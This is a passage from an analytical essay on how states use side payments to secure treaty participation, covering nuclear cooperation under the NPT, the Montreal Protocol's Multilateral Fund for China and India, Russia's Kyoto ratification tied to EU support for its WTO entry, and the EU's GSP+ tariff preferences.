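Researchers have since looked for a general pattern beyond India. Miller describes three ways in which a civilian programme could contribute to a bomb. It could provide the means, by training scientists and producing plutonium. It could create a motive, if the nuclear establishment came to want weapons for the sake of its own budget and prestige. It could also provide political cover for buying sensitive equipment abroad.

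If civilian nuclear programmes give states the means to build weapons, they should make states more likely both to start a weapons effort and to succeed. If they instead give states a new motive, they should affect only the decision to start, and if they provide cover, they should affect only the chance of success.

*Spreading Temptation* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, makes the best-known case that assistance is dangerous. Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to begin a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. He found the link even for help that most people consider harmless, such as training scientists. He argues that a government that already has experts and facilities expects a bomb to cost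 less, so it may be tempted to build one in a crisis that would not have justified starting from nothing.

In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined the IAEA's own technical cooperation and found that states that received Agency help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, were more likely to have weapons programmes. This result directly challenges the NPT bargain, because the Agency that inspects for weapons also provides the assistance. But it concerns only fuel-cycle assistance and gives no reason to worry about help with radiotherapy or pest control.

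Miller asked instead whether states with nuclear power, or with power reactors under construction, were more likely to seek weapons. He found no statistically significant difference. Among states that already had a weapons programme, those with nuclear power were not significantly more likely to succeed either. He accepts that nuclear power makes a bomb technically easier, but argues that it also brings political restraints. Intelligence agencies have more to watch, because the facilities are visible and the country regularly buys from foreign companies. The reactors also usually come with safeguards, and a country that depends on nuclear electricity has more to lose from sanctions. Miller regards his evidence for these restraints as preliminary.

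The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. Fuhrmann's cooperation agreements include those for research reactors, like the one Canada gave India. Such a reactor generates no electricity, so Miller does not count a country as having nuclear power just because it has one. Ordinary power stations could therefore pose little proliferation risk even if research reactors and fuel technology pose more. Miller also cites a study by Matthew Kroenig that links sensitive nuclear assistance to weapons.

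All of this research also has the problem that countries do not receive assistance at random. A government already considering nuclear weapons has good reason to sign civilian agreements and ask for help with reprocessing. The help would then be a result of its plans, not their cause. Researchers can control for visible threats, but not for intentions that a government keeps secret.

The results are even harder to interpret because so few states have started weapons programmes. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in 200 states without assistance starts a programme in a given year, compared with 1 in 100 states with it. The risk is twice as high with assistance, yet 99 of every 100 assisted states don't start a programme that year. With so few cases, a study could easily miss a real difference of this size, so Miller's finding does not prove that nuclear power has no effect. Nor would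 a large percentage increase in risk mean that most recipients misuse the assistance.

The evidence is strong enough to justify treating fuel technology differently from other help, but it does not support the broader fear that offering states civilian nuclear technology generally defeats the purpose of the treaty. If Miller is right, a continuing supply of fuel and services may even help keep a state in the treaty, since the state would lose that supply if it broke its commitments. A single transfer, like India's reactor, creates no such incentive.

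### The quarrel over Article IV

Developing states object that they accepted permanent limits in return for the "fullest possible exchange" and that suppliers then added conditions the treaty does not contain. They object most to rules that treat enrichment and reprocessing as "sensitive", a category that does not appear in the treaty. They do not reject every control, because the NPT itself requires safeguards on nuclear exports.

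Supplier states reply that Article IV does not oblige anyone to make any particular transfer, and that buyers and sellers trade more readily when they trust that the goods will not end up in weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group defended its rules this way before another review conference committee, according to a transcript published by the United Nations. It added that the parties had recognised the importance of export controls in the document they agreed in 2010.

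The suppliers have the stronger case on the treaty's text, because states tried to write a duty to supply into it and failed. Goodman adds that there is little empirical evidence that export controls have infringed anyone's rights, and that nuclear cooperation has grown steadily. He worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, so he knows the negotiations well but comes from the supplier side. His evidence may also miss part of the problem, because a country that expects a refusal may never make a request.

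The complaint makes more sense as one about bargaining power. The treaty was originally to last 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it. Until then, developing states could threaten to withhold their agreement to an extension. They gave up that leverage in 1995, when they joined in extending the treaty indefinitely. Suppliers remained free to change the conditions of sale. States can still withdraw from the treaty, but few would consider doing so over a dispute about an export licence.

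This history helps explain why a 2004 offer from President George W. Bush met with suspicion. He proposed reliable access to reactor fuel for countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. The trade was reasonable on paper, since a guaranteed supply would save a small country the expense of an enrichment plant, but some governments saw it as an attempt to take away a right they had kept in 1968. They worried about the supplier countries' control of fuel and did not want to give up the option of making their own in a deal with those same countries.

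The same positions reappeared at the review conference in New York in April and May 2026. China called for an end to "excessively restrictive and discriminatory" export controls. Cameroon wanted any measure limiting access to be justified under the treaty and open to regular review by all parties, which would have given buyers a say in the suppliers' rules. Norway and Canada objected to draft language that described controls as obstacles, and Canada singled out a call to eliminate "undue constraints". Japan said controls helped peaceful trade by building trust.

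Britain went further and asked the conference to state that the NPT gives no standalone right to enrichment or reprocessing. Iran's delegate, by contrast, said that the right to peaceful nuclear energy was subject to no conditions and that the treaty set no numerical limit on enrichment. He was correct about the limit, but Article IV does set a condition, which is conformity with the treaty's ban on weapons. Goodman takes a position between the two. He reads the treaty as neither granting a specific right to these technologies nor generally forbidding them, and says that whether a particular activity is allowed depends on the state's compliance with its other obligations.

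The conference settled none of this. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the president prepared four revised drafts and did not submit the last one for adoption. That draft still had a section on peaceful uses. A dispute over a paragraph on Iran's nuclear programme finally prevented agreement, and the account does not mention export controls as a cause. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document, an outcome the president called "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Article IV remains binding in its original wording, and the parties will next review it in 2031.

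## Paying the added cost: the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

The governments that revised the Montreal Protocol in 1990 promised that richer members would pay, through a new Multilateral Fund, "all agreed incremental costs" that developing members faced in giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. This promise was much more exact than Article IV of the NPT, which named no sum and obliged no particular country to supply anything. The governments most wanted to attract China and India, which had refused to join in 1987.

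### Why China and India stayed out

Neither country used much of the chemicals at the time. Talbot's 1992 legal commentary, *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*, cites a newspaper figure of 10,000 tons for India's CFC production in 1990, or about 12 grams for each of its roughly 850 million people. The 1987 treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply as long as they used less than 300 grams per person a year, so India could have multiplied its use about 25 times without exceeding the limit.

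The same limit would have allowed India about 255,000 tonnes a year and China, with 1.1 billion people, about 330,000. Together, these amounts equal almost two-thirds of annual world production in the early 1970s. The treaty's early limits were therefore no obstacle to either country.

*Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010) reports that China and India invested in ozone-depleting chemicals throughout the 1980s. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Refrigerators were spreading, and the treaty would have required cuts just as demand took off.

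Substitutes were also expensive. Talbot gives a 1987 price of $0.50 a pound for a common CFC and a projected 1994 price of $3 for HFC-134a, a replacement refrigerant. If India had replaced its 10,000 tons pound for pound at those prices, it would have paid roughly $55 million more each year, not counting new factory equipment.

Foreign companies held the patents on many of the substitutes. India worried most about chemicals meant to replace CFCs for only a few decades, because its manufacturers would depend on foreign suppliers and then have to switch again. Indian critics called this "green imperialism". They also objected that developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but consumed 88 per cent of CFCs.

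China and India insisted that industrialised countries pay all the incremental costs. At a conference in London in 1989, China's environment commissioner proposed a global fund, paid for entirely by those countries, and asked for free substitutes. India pressed especially hard for the technology, so that its companies could make the substitutes themselves.

Developing countries had bargaining power because of the pollution they could still cause. Talbot reports that China, India, Brazil and Indonesia could have more than doubled annual CFC production even if they had joined and followed the rules for developing countries. Existing members therefore needed these countries both to join and to forgo much of the growth that the treaty allowed, which gave existing members a reason to pay for early conversion.

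### The London bargain

In May 1990 the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, Mostafa Tolba, proposed a three-year interim arrangement to cover developing members' incremental costs. The United States opposed a new fund, partly because it feared it would set a precedent for a far more expensive climate treaty. It dropped its opposition in mid-June under pressure from allies, members of Congress and American industry.

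UNEP's record of the London meeting later that month lists conditions from "a major potential contributor", presumably the United States. The contributor required that the programme not create a new bureaucracy or set a precedent for other negotiations. The final text gave existing agencies most of the work and stated that the arrangement was "without prejudice" to any future arrangements on other environmental issues.

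The parties created an interim fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, which could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. The terms did not name China or India, but according to Tieszen's master's report in economics, *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund* (2010), both countries made ratification conditional on a commitment to raise the fund to $240 million.

According to UNEP's record, the Chinese and Indian delegates promised in June 1990 only to recommend the treaty to their governments. This contradicts Pfluger's claim that the two countries signed within a day of each other that month. China acceded in June 1991 and India in June 1992. In December 1992, a British minister referred in Parliament to the "US$240 million fund" (Hansard 1992).

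These sums were small compared with the expected cost. Tieszen, citing a 1996 study by Holly Sims, gives initial estimates of $1.4 billion in aid for China and $1.964 billion for India. The enlarged fund would have covered about 7 per cent of that combined total, and it had to serve other developing countries too. If China and India had split the extra $80 million equally, China would have received less than 3 per cent of its estimated cost and India about 2 per cent.

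The interim fund alone therefore cannot explain why both governments joined. The more valuable offer was the commitment to meet all agreed incremental costs, which would continue after 1993, but they had to trust that donors would keep refilling the fund. One non-party at the London meeting pointed out that the fund was only temporary and that agreement on technology was not assured.

The cost estimates also call for some caution. UNEP's record of an earlier negotiating session shows that China, India, Brazil and Egypt were preparing their own incremental-cost studies for the talks, and a government that expects reimbursement has a reason to estimate high. India's figure was surprisingly larger than China's, given that China had three times as many CFC factories, although India's many small users may have been more expensive to convert.

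### How the offer changed each country's decision

| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| CFC factories in 1989 | 12 | 4 |
| Early estimate of aid needed | $1.4 billion | $1.964 billion |
| Main users of the chemicals | Large exporters, such as refrigerator makers, and small domestic firms | Two-thirds in small-scale and informal businesses |
| Support for joining at home | Environment agency and scientists | Very little |
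| Main attraction | Money, newer technology and access to export markets | Money and technology, plus relief from trade sanctions |
| Accession | June 1991 | June 1992 |

Before the London meeting, China faced a large cost for a benefit that it would partly receive anyway if other countries cut their emissions. If the fund repaid the full cost, estimated at $1.4 billion, even a modest gain from membership would be enough to make joining worthwhile. If it repaid only 80 per cent, the gains from membership would have to be worth $280 million more to China than those from staying out.

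Pfluger describes several such gains for China. It had begun opening its economy in the late 1970s and wanted to modernise its factories and keep selling to treaty members. Its environment agency expected to gain staff, training and authority by managing the fund's projects. Chinese scientists had been urging action since at least 1986. Joining also brought prestige, because China had helped shape the London terms.

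An 80 per cent repayment would have left India $393 million short. India also had several concerns that would not appear in a factory's accounts. The government did not know how to find thousands of small users, many of them barely profitable. It expected political trouble from closing or changing their businesses, and accepting foreign money was also controversial. The environment ministry saw the phase-out as costly and unpopular, and scientists preferred to work on local pollution.

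The fund could repay the cost of new machinery much more easily than it could address these objections, which may be why India joined a year later than China. Pfluger concludes that side payments mattered most for both countries, but that India also wanted to avoid trade sanctions. He relies mainly on earlier published studies, so his ranking of the motives is an interpretation that government records don't establish.

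### Who pays, and for what

The 300-gram limit helped determine which countries paid into the fund and which could receive money from it. Developing members below the limit could apply for money and did not have to contribute. Developed members paid, as did some richer developing ones, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. One non-party with higher consumption complained in London that it fell "awkwardly" between the rules for the two groups.

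The parties based contributions on the United Nations' budget scale, with a ceiling of 25 per cent. For each of the first three years, the United States owed $13.3 million, Japan $7.1 million, the Soviet Union $6.3 million and West Germany $5.1 million. Britain's share over three years came to $9.15 million, very close to the minimum Thatcher had offered. Because the scale was fixed, donors could discuss the total without renegotiating every country's share each time.

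*Decision II/8*, published by the UN's Ozone Secretariat, also allowed a donor to provide up to 20 per cent of its contribution through direct cooperation with a developing country. The projects had to relate strictly to compliance, provide additional resources and meet agreed incremental costs. A donor could therefore favour its own companies or partners to some extent, but it could not count ordinary aid towards its contribution.

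The London meeting adopted a list of incremental costs that includes converting equipment, retraining workers, buying patents and paying the higher running costs of substitutes. Consider a factory that makes 200,000 refrigerators a year. The figures are invented, except that the refrigerant costs $2.50 more per pound, as in Talbot's comparison:

| Item | Total spending | Incremental cost |
|---|---|---|
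| New charging and insulation equipment | $1,200,000 | $900,000 |
| Expansion of the production line | $500,000 | $0 |
| Retraining | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Patent licence | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| More expensive refrigerant for two years | $330,000 | $330,000 |
| Savings from less waste | −$80,000 | −$80,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,200,000** | **$1,400,000** |

The fund excludes $300,000 of the equipment because the owner was about to replace some worn-out machines anyway. It excludes the expansion because the treaty did not require a larger factory. The refrigerant adds $165,000 a year, assuming 150 grams in each refrigerator, or about 66,000 pounds in total.

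This method gives both sides a rule for dividing the gains. A state receives enough to cover its loss but cannot claim a share of what other countries gain from its participation. In the earlier example, where the state's minimum price was 25 and its entry was worth 90 to others, the payment would be near 25.

The rule still leaves much room for dispute, because nobody can observe what the factory would have done without the treaty. The owner could claim that the old machines would have lasted another ten years, or the government could ask for four years of refrigerant costs instead of two. This is why the word "agreed" matters in the promise to pay "all agreed incremental costs".

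### Who controls the money

Donors and recipients disagreed over whether the World Bank or the parties should run the fund, and they settled on involving both. The Bank would manage the investment programme under an Executive Committee with seven members from donor countries and seven from recipient countries. The committee approves larger projects (in the early years, those with incremental costs above $500,000) and hears appeals from governments over smaller ones.

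The committee tries to reach consensus. If it fails, a decision needs two-thirds of those voting and a majority within both the donor and recipient groups. When all seven donors and seven recipients vote, a proposal needs at least ten votes, including at least four from each group, so four members of either group can block it.

Donors usually expect more influence over their own money, but sharing control meant that recipients might accept the fund's refusals more readily. China and India could not serve on the first committee because they had not yet joined the Protocol. Joining would give them access to the fund's money and a possible vote on how it was spent.

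The amended treaty also protected recipients in case donors failed to pay. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), developing members' ability to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the promises on finance and technology. A government that has taken "all practicable steps" can notify the secretariat that it cannot comply because of inadequate support. The parties then consider the case at their next meeting, and until then no one can start non-compliance proceedings against that government.

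The parties decide what to do, again by a majority on each side, so the clause does not automatically excuse the state. But donors cannot simply withhold the money and then punish recipients for failing to comply. The NPT had no comparable protection for a state that gave up weapons and then received less technology than it expected.

### The ban on trade with non-parties

Alongside the money, the protocol penalized non-members through trade restrictions. Members could not trade the main chemicals with non-members, and the London text also provided for a ban on importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, from them. Members would consider restricting goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, and they promised to discourage exports of the relevant technology.

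A state outside the treaty could be exempted from the bans if the parties found that it fully complied with the treaty's controls. This made the bans easier to defend as environmental policy, because they did not punish a state simply for refusing to join. A state that had joined the original treaty but rejected a later amendment counted as an outsider for the chemicals the amendment added.

The bans affected countries differently. A small country with no CFC factory had to import CFCs to maintain its refrigerators. By June 1990 the treaty's members accounted for more than 90 per cent of world production and consumption, so the export ban due in 1993 threatened to cut such a country off from most of its possible suppliers. China and India made their own CFCs and had less to fear from an interruption in supply. Once they joined, they could no longer supply countries outside the treaty, so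 paying them to join also strengthened the ban against those countries.

China's exporters were vulnerable in another way, because members might stop buying refrigerators that contained CFCs. The threat of such a ban gave exporters a reason to convert even without a grant, but gave none to a foam maker that sold only within China. Pfluger reports that the fund motivated these domestic businesses, which is some of the clearest evidence that money achieved something the trade measures could not.

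The timing also suggests that the money mattered more than the trade bans. The 1987 treaty already contained a trade ban, but China and India stayed out and began to move towards joining only after the parties offered finance and technology in 1990. However, the bans were also becoming more threatening. The first import ban started in 1990, the treaty's membership was growing, and India joined about six months before the export ban was due to begin.

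Money was probably a stronger inducement than the ban for China, and it was probably necessary for India too. The ban made refusing to join less attractive and may have been decisive for India, where the fund left more objections unresolved. For small importing countries, the ban could easily have mattered more than the grants.

### Results

Tieszen puts the fund's total support at more than $2.5 billion by 2010. China had received $851 million by July 2009, about one-third of the total and about 60 per cent of the early estimate for China, without adjusting for inflation. The estimate may have been too high, substitutes may have become cheaper than expected, or China may have paid part of the cost itself. Pfluger says the fund covered most of the cost of the transition.

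China accounted for a much larger share of the chemicals than of the money. Projects for its factories and users covered about 256,000 tonnes, or 59 per cent of the total listed for the fund's main recipients. India came second with about 57,000 tonnes, or 13 per cent. These figures combine production and consumption, so they include some chemicals twice, once when made and once when used.

On these figures, the fund spent roughly $3,300 per tonne in China and $9,700 elsewhere. The comparison is imprecise because some spending went to training and administration and the list leaves out small recipients. But it fits Tieszen's observation that the fund put efficiency before equity. China had large plants and a lot of chemicals to eliminate, while a small country might need a national office and a training programme to eliminate a few tonnes.

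Membership also gave China a continuing reason to comply, since developing members that failed to meet the fund's requirements could lose access to its money. The agreements to close CFC factories also tied money to compliance. In 1999 the Executive Committee agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end CFC production by 2010, in yearly instalments that depended on checks that output had fallen. China ended general production in 2007 and India in 2008.

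According to the Ozone Secretariat, countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The fund is only partly responsible. Rich countries made large cuts at their own expense, and companies developed substitutes partly because the treaty guaranteed them a market. But developing countries could have cancelled out much of that progress if their use of these substances had kept growing.

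Donors did not always pay. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex X* lists $21.4 million in unpaid contributions for 1991 to 1996 from ten states that had ratified the London Amendment late or not at all. Ukraine owed $12.1 million, more than half the total, followed by Belarus with $3.3 million and Poland with $2.9 million. Under the original scale of contributions, the Soviet Union and its republics had counted as developed donors, shortly before their economies collapsed.

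Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VIII/6*, the parties limited the duty to contribute, from 1997, to developed members that had accepted the London Amendment. A state could therefore avoid future contributions by rejecting the amendment, but it would then be treated as a non-party for the additional chemicals the amendment controlled and face the trade ban on them. The ban gave donors a reason to accept the duty to pay, although the amendment's finance article set no penalty for paying late.

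### The dispute over technology and amounts

India's concern about technology was harder to satisfy. Pfluger says that the London Amendment required developed countries to transfer the best substitutes, but it only requires members to take "every practicable step" to ensure that transfers happen quickly and under "fair and most favourable conditions". Governments could not readily promise more, because private companies owned most of the technology and wanted to protect their patents.

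A developing country's delegate in London found it inconsistent that developed countries were designing laws to stop exports of ozone-destroying technology, yet said they could not guarantee exports of technology that protected the ozone layer. Another delegate wanted the transfers to be free. Others asked for fair prices and warned against letting a few companies make exorbitant profits. DuPont, a major American chemical company, and SRF, an Indian one, attended as observers.

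The donors responded by letting the fund pay for patents, designs and royalties. This helps if price is the only obstacle to getting a licence, but it does not force a company to sell to a potential competitor. It may even let the owner charge more, since the buyer is spending someone else's money. The fund could also pay for imported substitutes, which would keep a factory running but leave India with the dependence it wanted to avoid.

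Developing countries also complained about the amount of money offered. One delegate in London called the existing offers inadequate, and several wanted finance without conditions. Donors accepted some responsibility under the principle that polluters should pay, and some assured recipients that their contributions would not reduce other aid. One delegate wanted guidelines to make countries' cost studies comparable. Tieszen credits India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, with helping to win better terms, but critics at home thought she should have used the developing countries' leverage to demand even more.

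Early payments came slowly. Britain's schedule implied contributions of about $6.1 million for 1991 and 1992, but in December 1992 the British minister said his government had paid $3.4 million. He said this covered its full share of approved projects and support costs up to June. Recipients had to prepare projects and get them approved before much of the money could reach them, so a large pledge did not mean factories could start converting immediately.

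The problem of matching money to projects has recurred in the fund's latest negotiations. The fund's work now includes HFCs, which the parties added to the treaty through the 2016 Kigali Amendment. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. By October 2026 the fund had approved initial plans worth $174.5 million in 91 countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

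Donors provided a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported during the talks. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, about 28 per cent less than for the previous three years and 41 to 57 per cent of the estimated need.

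Only $360 million of the new total is in new contributions; the other $335 million is carried over from earlier budgets. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package "adequate" and says it addresses the efficient use of unspent funds. Donors could reasonably ask why they should provide much more while so much remained unspent. Recipients could answer that money may go unspent because projects take years to prepare, which does not reduce the need.

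If the money falls short, a developing member can invoke the 1990 clause and tell the other parties that it cannot comply without more support. If they cannot reach consensus on a response, any decision needs a majority of donors and a majority of recipients.

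## Trading support on another issue: Russia's Kyoto ratification and tariff preferences

The European Union offered Russia help joining the World Trade Organization (WTO), rather than money, in return for ratifying the Kyoto Protocol, which limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Russia had applied to join the WTO in 1993, and in 2004 SpaceDaily described it as the largest nation still outside the 147-member body. An applicant has to agree terms with every member that asks for a separate deal. The EU accounted for more than half of Russia's trade, so its consent mattered a lot to Russia.

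### Why the treaty depended on Russia

Kyoto could enter into force only after at least 55 states had ratified it, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Enough states had ratified by 2002, but the emissions threshold was harder to reach because President George W. Bush had rejected the treaty in 2001.

| Industrialised countries | Share of the group's 1990 emissions (%) |
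|---|---|
| All | 100 |
| All except the United States (36.1) | 63.9 |
| All except the United States and Russia (17.4) | 46.5 |
| Those that had ratified by early 2004 | 44.2 |
| The same countries plus Russia | 61.6 |

Without the United States, the treaty could take effect only if the other countries that stayed out had a combined emissions share of no more than 8.9 per cent. Russia's share was almost twice that, so its ratification had become necessary, as BuildingGreen reported in *Russia Tentatively Commits to Kyoto* (2004).

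The ratification threshold protected governments from being bound by Kyoto while the biggest emitters stayed out. But once the United States had refused to ratify, the threshold also allowed Russia to demand something in return for ratifying. Several states had already used the same leverage to win concessions in the 2001 talks on Kyoto's rules.

### From doubt to ratification

In September 2002 Russia's prime minister said ratification would come soon. A year later, at a climate conference in Moscow, President Vladimir Putin declined to give a date and joked that in a warmer climate Russians would spend less on fur coats. His economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, said in December 2003 that Russia could not ratify the treaty as it stood because it would hold back growth. The Russian Academy of Sciences advised against ratification in May 2004.

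The WTO talks were going badly too. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol* reports that in October 2003 the EU set six conditions for Russian entry, all about liberalising Russia's energy market. In April 2004 a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington research institute, proposed that Putin commit Russia to higher gas prices and to ratifying Kyoto in exchange for the EU's agreement to Russia's WTO accession. It suggested a settlement by the EU–Russia summit on 21 May.

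The EU and Russia signed their WTO agreement at that summit. Putin told reporters that the EU had met Russia halfway and that this "cannot but affect positively our position on the Kyoto Protocol", according to DW's *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO*. He promised to speed up ratification. The cabinet approved ratification on 30 September, and the Duma, the lower house of parliament, voted for it on 22 October by 334 to 73. Russia deposited its ratification on 18 November, and Kyoto entered into force ninety days later, on 16 February 2005.

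### What each side gave up

Russia accepted average tariff ceilings of 7.6 per cent on industrial goods, 11 per cent on fish and 13 per cent on farm products. It also agreed to meat import quotas worth about €600 million a year, commitments in many service industries and, by 2013, fairer charges for European airlines flying over Siberia. These terms come from *Afspraak met EU brengt Rusland dichter bij lidmaatschap WHO* (2004), an English-language summary of the deal. Countries joining the WTO normally make concessions of this kind, so these were conditions of Russia's entry, separate from Kyoto.

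The EU's concession was to drop most of its demands on energy and some on services:

| Subject | What the EU had wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Price of gas for Russian industry, per thousand cubic metres | The export price, over $100 | A rise from $27–28 to $37–42 by 2006 and $49–57 by 2010 |
| Russian gas pipelines | Access for other companies | No access |
| Banking and insurance | Freedom to open branches | No such freedom |

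According to Bellona, an environmental group, the EU originally demanded that Russia raise its gas price to five times the existing level. Russia agreed to roughly double the price, which it already planned to do under its own energy strategy. A press report collected by European Sources Online called this a big win for Russia, which also had until 2007 to liberalise its telecoms market. Pascal Lamy, the EU's trade commissioner, admitted that the EU had not obtained what it wanted, according to Agence Europe's *Lamy regrets Russia's refusal to open up its banking and insurance market* (2004).

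The EU gave up a gas demand that it might never have won. The Carnegie Endowment commentary called the demand shaky, because Russia could argue that it went beyond WTO rules and the EU had not deregulated its own gas market. Russia still gained a good deal, since cheap gas helped its metal and chemical exporters.

### Did the European Union buy ratification?

Journalists at the time mostly described the deal as a trade. VOA reported that Moscow had agreed to speed up ratification in return for the WTO terms, and BuildingGreen reported that the EU would support Russia only if it ratified. The summary of the deal contains no such condition and mentions Kyoto only in a remark that higher gas prices would encourage efficiency. Putin gave no date for ratification, and he still needed a vote in parliament, which his supporters controlled.

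The unwritten bargain could hold because each side still had something the other wanted until Russia ratified in November. The EU signed first and waited six months for ratification, which looks risky, but Russia had yet to finish its accession talks with the whole WTO, where the EU could have made difficulties.

Russia also had its own financial reason to ratify. Kyoto required it to keep its average emissions in 2008–2012 at or below the 1990 level, and after the collapse of Soviet industry they were about a third below it. If emissions stayed that low, Russia could sell the unused third of its five-year allowance of 16.6 billion tonnes, or about 5.5 billion tonnes, to other industrialised countries. At a hypothetical price of $5 a tonne, it would earn more than $27 billion. However, the United States would probably have been the largest buyer, and without it such a price was uncertain.

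This surplus also weakens Illarionov's argument about growth. Emissions would have to rise by half to reach the limit. If they grew by 5 per cent a year from 2004, that would take just over eight years, until 2012. The limit also applied to average emissions over the whole period, not to any single year.

Ratification also offered Russia diplomatic standing, since it could rescue a treaty that the United States had abandoned and please European governments while giving up little. The Carnegie Endowment author thought that the decision was ultimately "pure foreign policy" and that Washington had hardly anything to offer in exchange. Domestic politics had also become easier. Russia's electricity monopoly favoured ratification because it hoped for foreign investment in cleaner plants. Putin's party won control of the Duma in December 2003 and he won re-election the following March, so by May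 he could overrule the treaty's opponents.

The surplus emission allowances and the prestige had been available for years, so they help explain why Russia could accept Kyoto more than why Putin moved toward ratification in May 2004. Russia's political calendar fits that timing fairly well, but the WTO agreement fits it best, and Putin himself linked the agreement to Kyoto. Since compliance would cost Russia almost nothing, even a small side payment could tip the decision.

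The WTO deal with the EU most probably led Russia to ratify earlier than it otherwise would have. But without the deal, Illarionov's side might have blocked ratification altogether. The public evidence is not enough to determine which is true.

### What the European Union got for it

Ratification did not require Russia to cut its emissions. It could even have done some harm, because any country that bought Russia's surplus allowances could emit more without an equal cut elsewhere. But Russia sold few of them.

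The EU benefited because Russia's ratification brought Kyoto into force, which made the limits on Europe, Japan and Canada legally binding and allowed the treaty's emissions trading system to start. This was worth far more to the EU than a promise about Russian gas prices. But the bargain did not give Russia a lasting interest in the treaty, and Russia refused to accept a limit for the second commitment period, which began in 2013.

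Russia waited much longer for its reward. Lamy thought WTO entry was unlikely before 2006, according to Agence Europe's *Satisfaction after agreement on WTO accession* (2004). Russia still needed agreements with the United States, China and others. Its customs union with Belarus and Kazakhstan caused more delay, as did a dispute with Georgia, a WTO member it had fought in 2008. Russia joined in August 2012, four months before Kyoto's first commitment period ended. The EU could give only its own consent to Russia's entry, and a state has reason to discount a benefit that also depends on the consent of others.

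### GSP+, a standing offer

The EU also links trade to treaties through a permanent scheme, the Generalised Scheme of Preferences (GSP), which lowers tariffs on imports from poorer countries. Under its Everything But Arms arrangement, the least developed countries pay no duty on any exports to the EU except arms. Other countries in the scheme get smaller tariff reductions, but they can qualify for larger ones under GSP+ if they ratify and apply a list of international conventions.

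The difference can be large, especially for clothing, which made up 59 per cent of imports under the whole scheme in 2024. If the ordinary duty on a garment is 12 per cent, an importer pays €12 on a €100 consignment. The standard scheme cuts this by a fifth, to €9.60, while GSP+ removes it. The European Commission's *Joint Report to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) estimates that GSP+ saves Cabo Verde's trade €12 million in duties, compared with €3.9 million under the standard scheme. Pakistan, the largest GSP+ beneficiary, received duty exemptions worth about €732 million in 2024, or 9 per cent of the value of its exports to the EU, according to The News' *EU flags Pakistan's patchy compliance with GSP commitments*.

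*Regulation (EU) No 978/2012* (2012) governs the scheme until the end of 2026. It lists 27 conventions on human rights, labour, the environment, drugs and corruption, including the Kyoto Protocol. The EU has therefore been rewarding developing countries for ratifying a treaty that set no emission limits for them.

Replacing these rules took almost five years. The Commission proposed new ones in 2021, but talks stalled, the old rules were extended, and a provisional agreement came only in December 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Review of the Generalised Scheme of Preferences (GSP) Regulation*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1395* (2026) will apply from January 2027 to the end of 2036. It lengthens the list of conventions to 32, according to *How the EU's GSP supports long-term stability for developing countries* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The additions include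 conventions on disability rights, labour inspection and organised crime, and the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change replaces Kyoto.

To qualify under the new rules, a country must meet these conditions:

- Its exports must be too narrow to protect it from economic shocks.
- It must have ratified every convention on the list, without reservations that defeat a convention's purpose.
- The Commission must not have found a serious failure to apply any of them.
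- It must promise to keep the conventions in force, publish a plan for applying them and accept monitoring.

The eight current members are Bolivia, Cabo Verde, Kyrgyzstan, Mongolia, Pakistan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Uzbekistan. They can keep their preferences until the end of 2028 but must reapply to remain members after that.

The Commission will review each member in three-year cycles, with at least one visit per cycle. It relies heavily on the findings of the conventions' own monitoring bodies. If it has a reasonable doubt about a member's compliance, it can open withdrawal proceedings, and the member then has to prove that it has complied. The longest each procedure should take depends on the ground:

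| Ground for withdrawal | Inquiry and decision | Wait before tariffs rise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a GSP+ promise | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Serious and systematic violation of a convention's principles | 12 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| The same, in urgent cases | 7 months | 1 month | 8 months |

In *New Generalised Scheme of Preferences approved for application in 2027* (2026), the European Commission presented the new urgent procedure as a way to strengthen accountability. Under all three procedures, a country that corrects the problem during the waiting period can keep its preferences.

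### Effects on ratification and practice

All eight GSP+ members kept all 27 conventions in force from 2023 to 2025 and entered no new reservations. This is weak evidence that tariff preferences caused them to ratify, because a country that hasn't ratified can't be a member. El Salvador is better evidence, because it refused for decades to ratify the two main international conventions on trade unions, then ratified them in 2006, when it would otherwise have lost its GSP+ preferences. Pakistan withdrew most of its reservations to the main treaty on civil and political rights in 2011, when it was seeking admission to the scheme.

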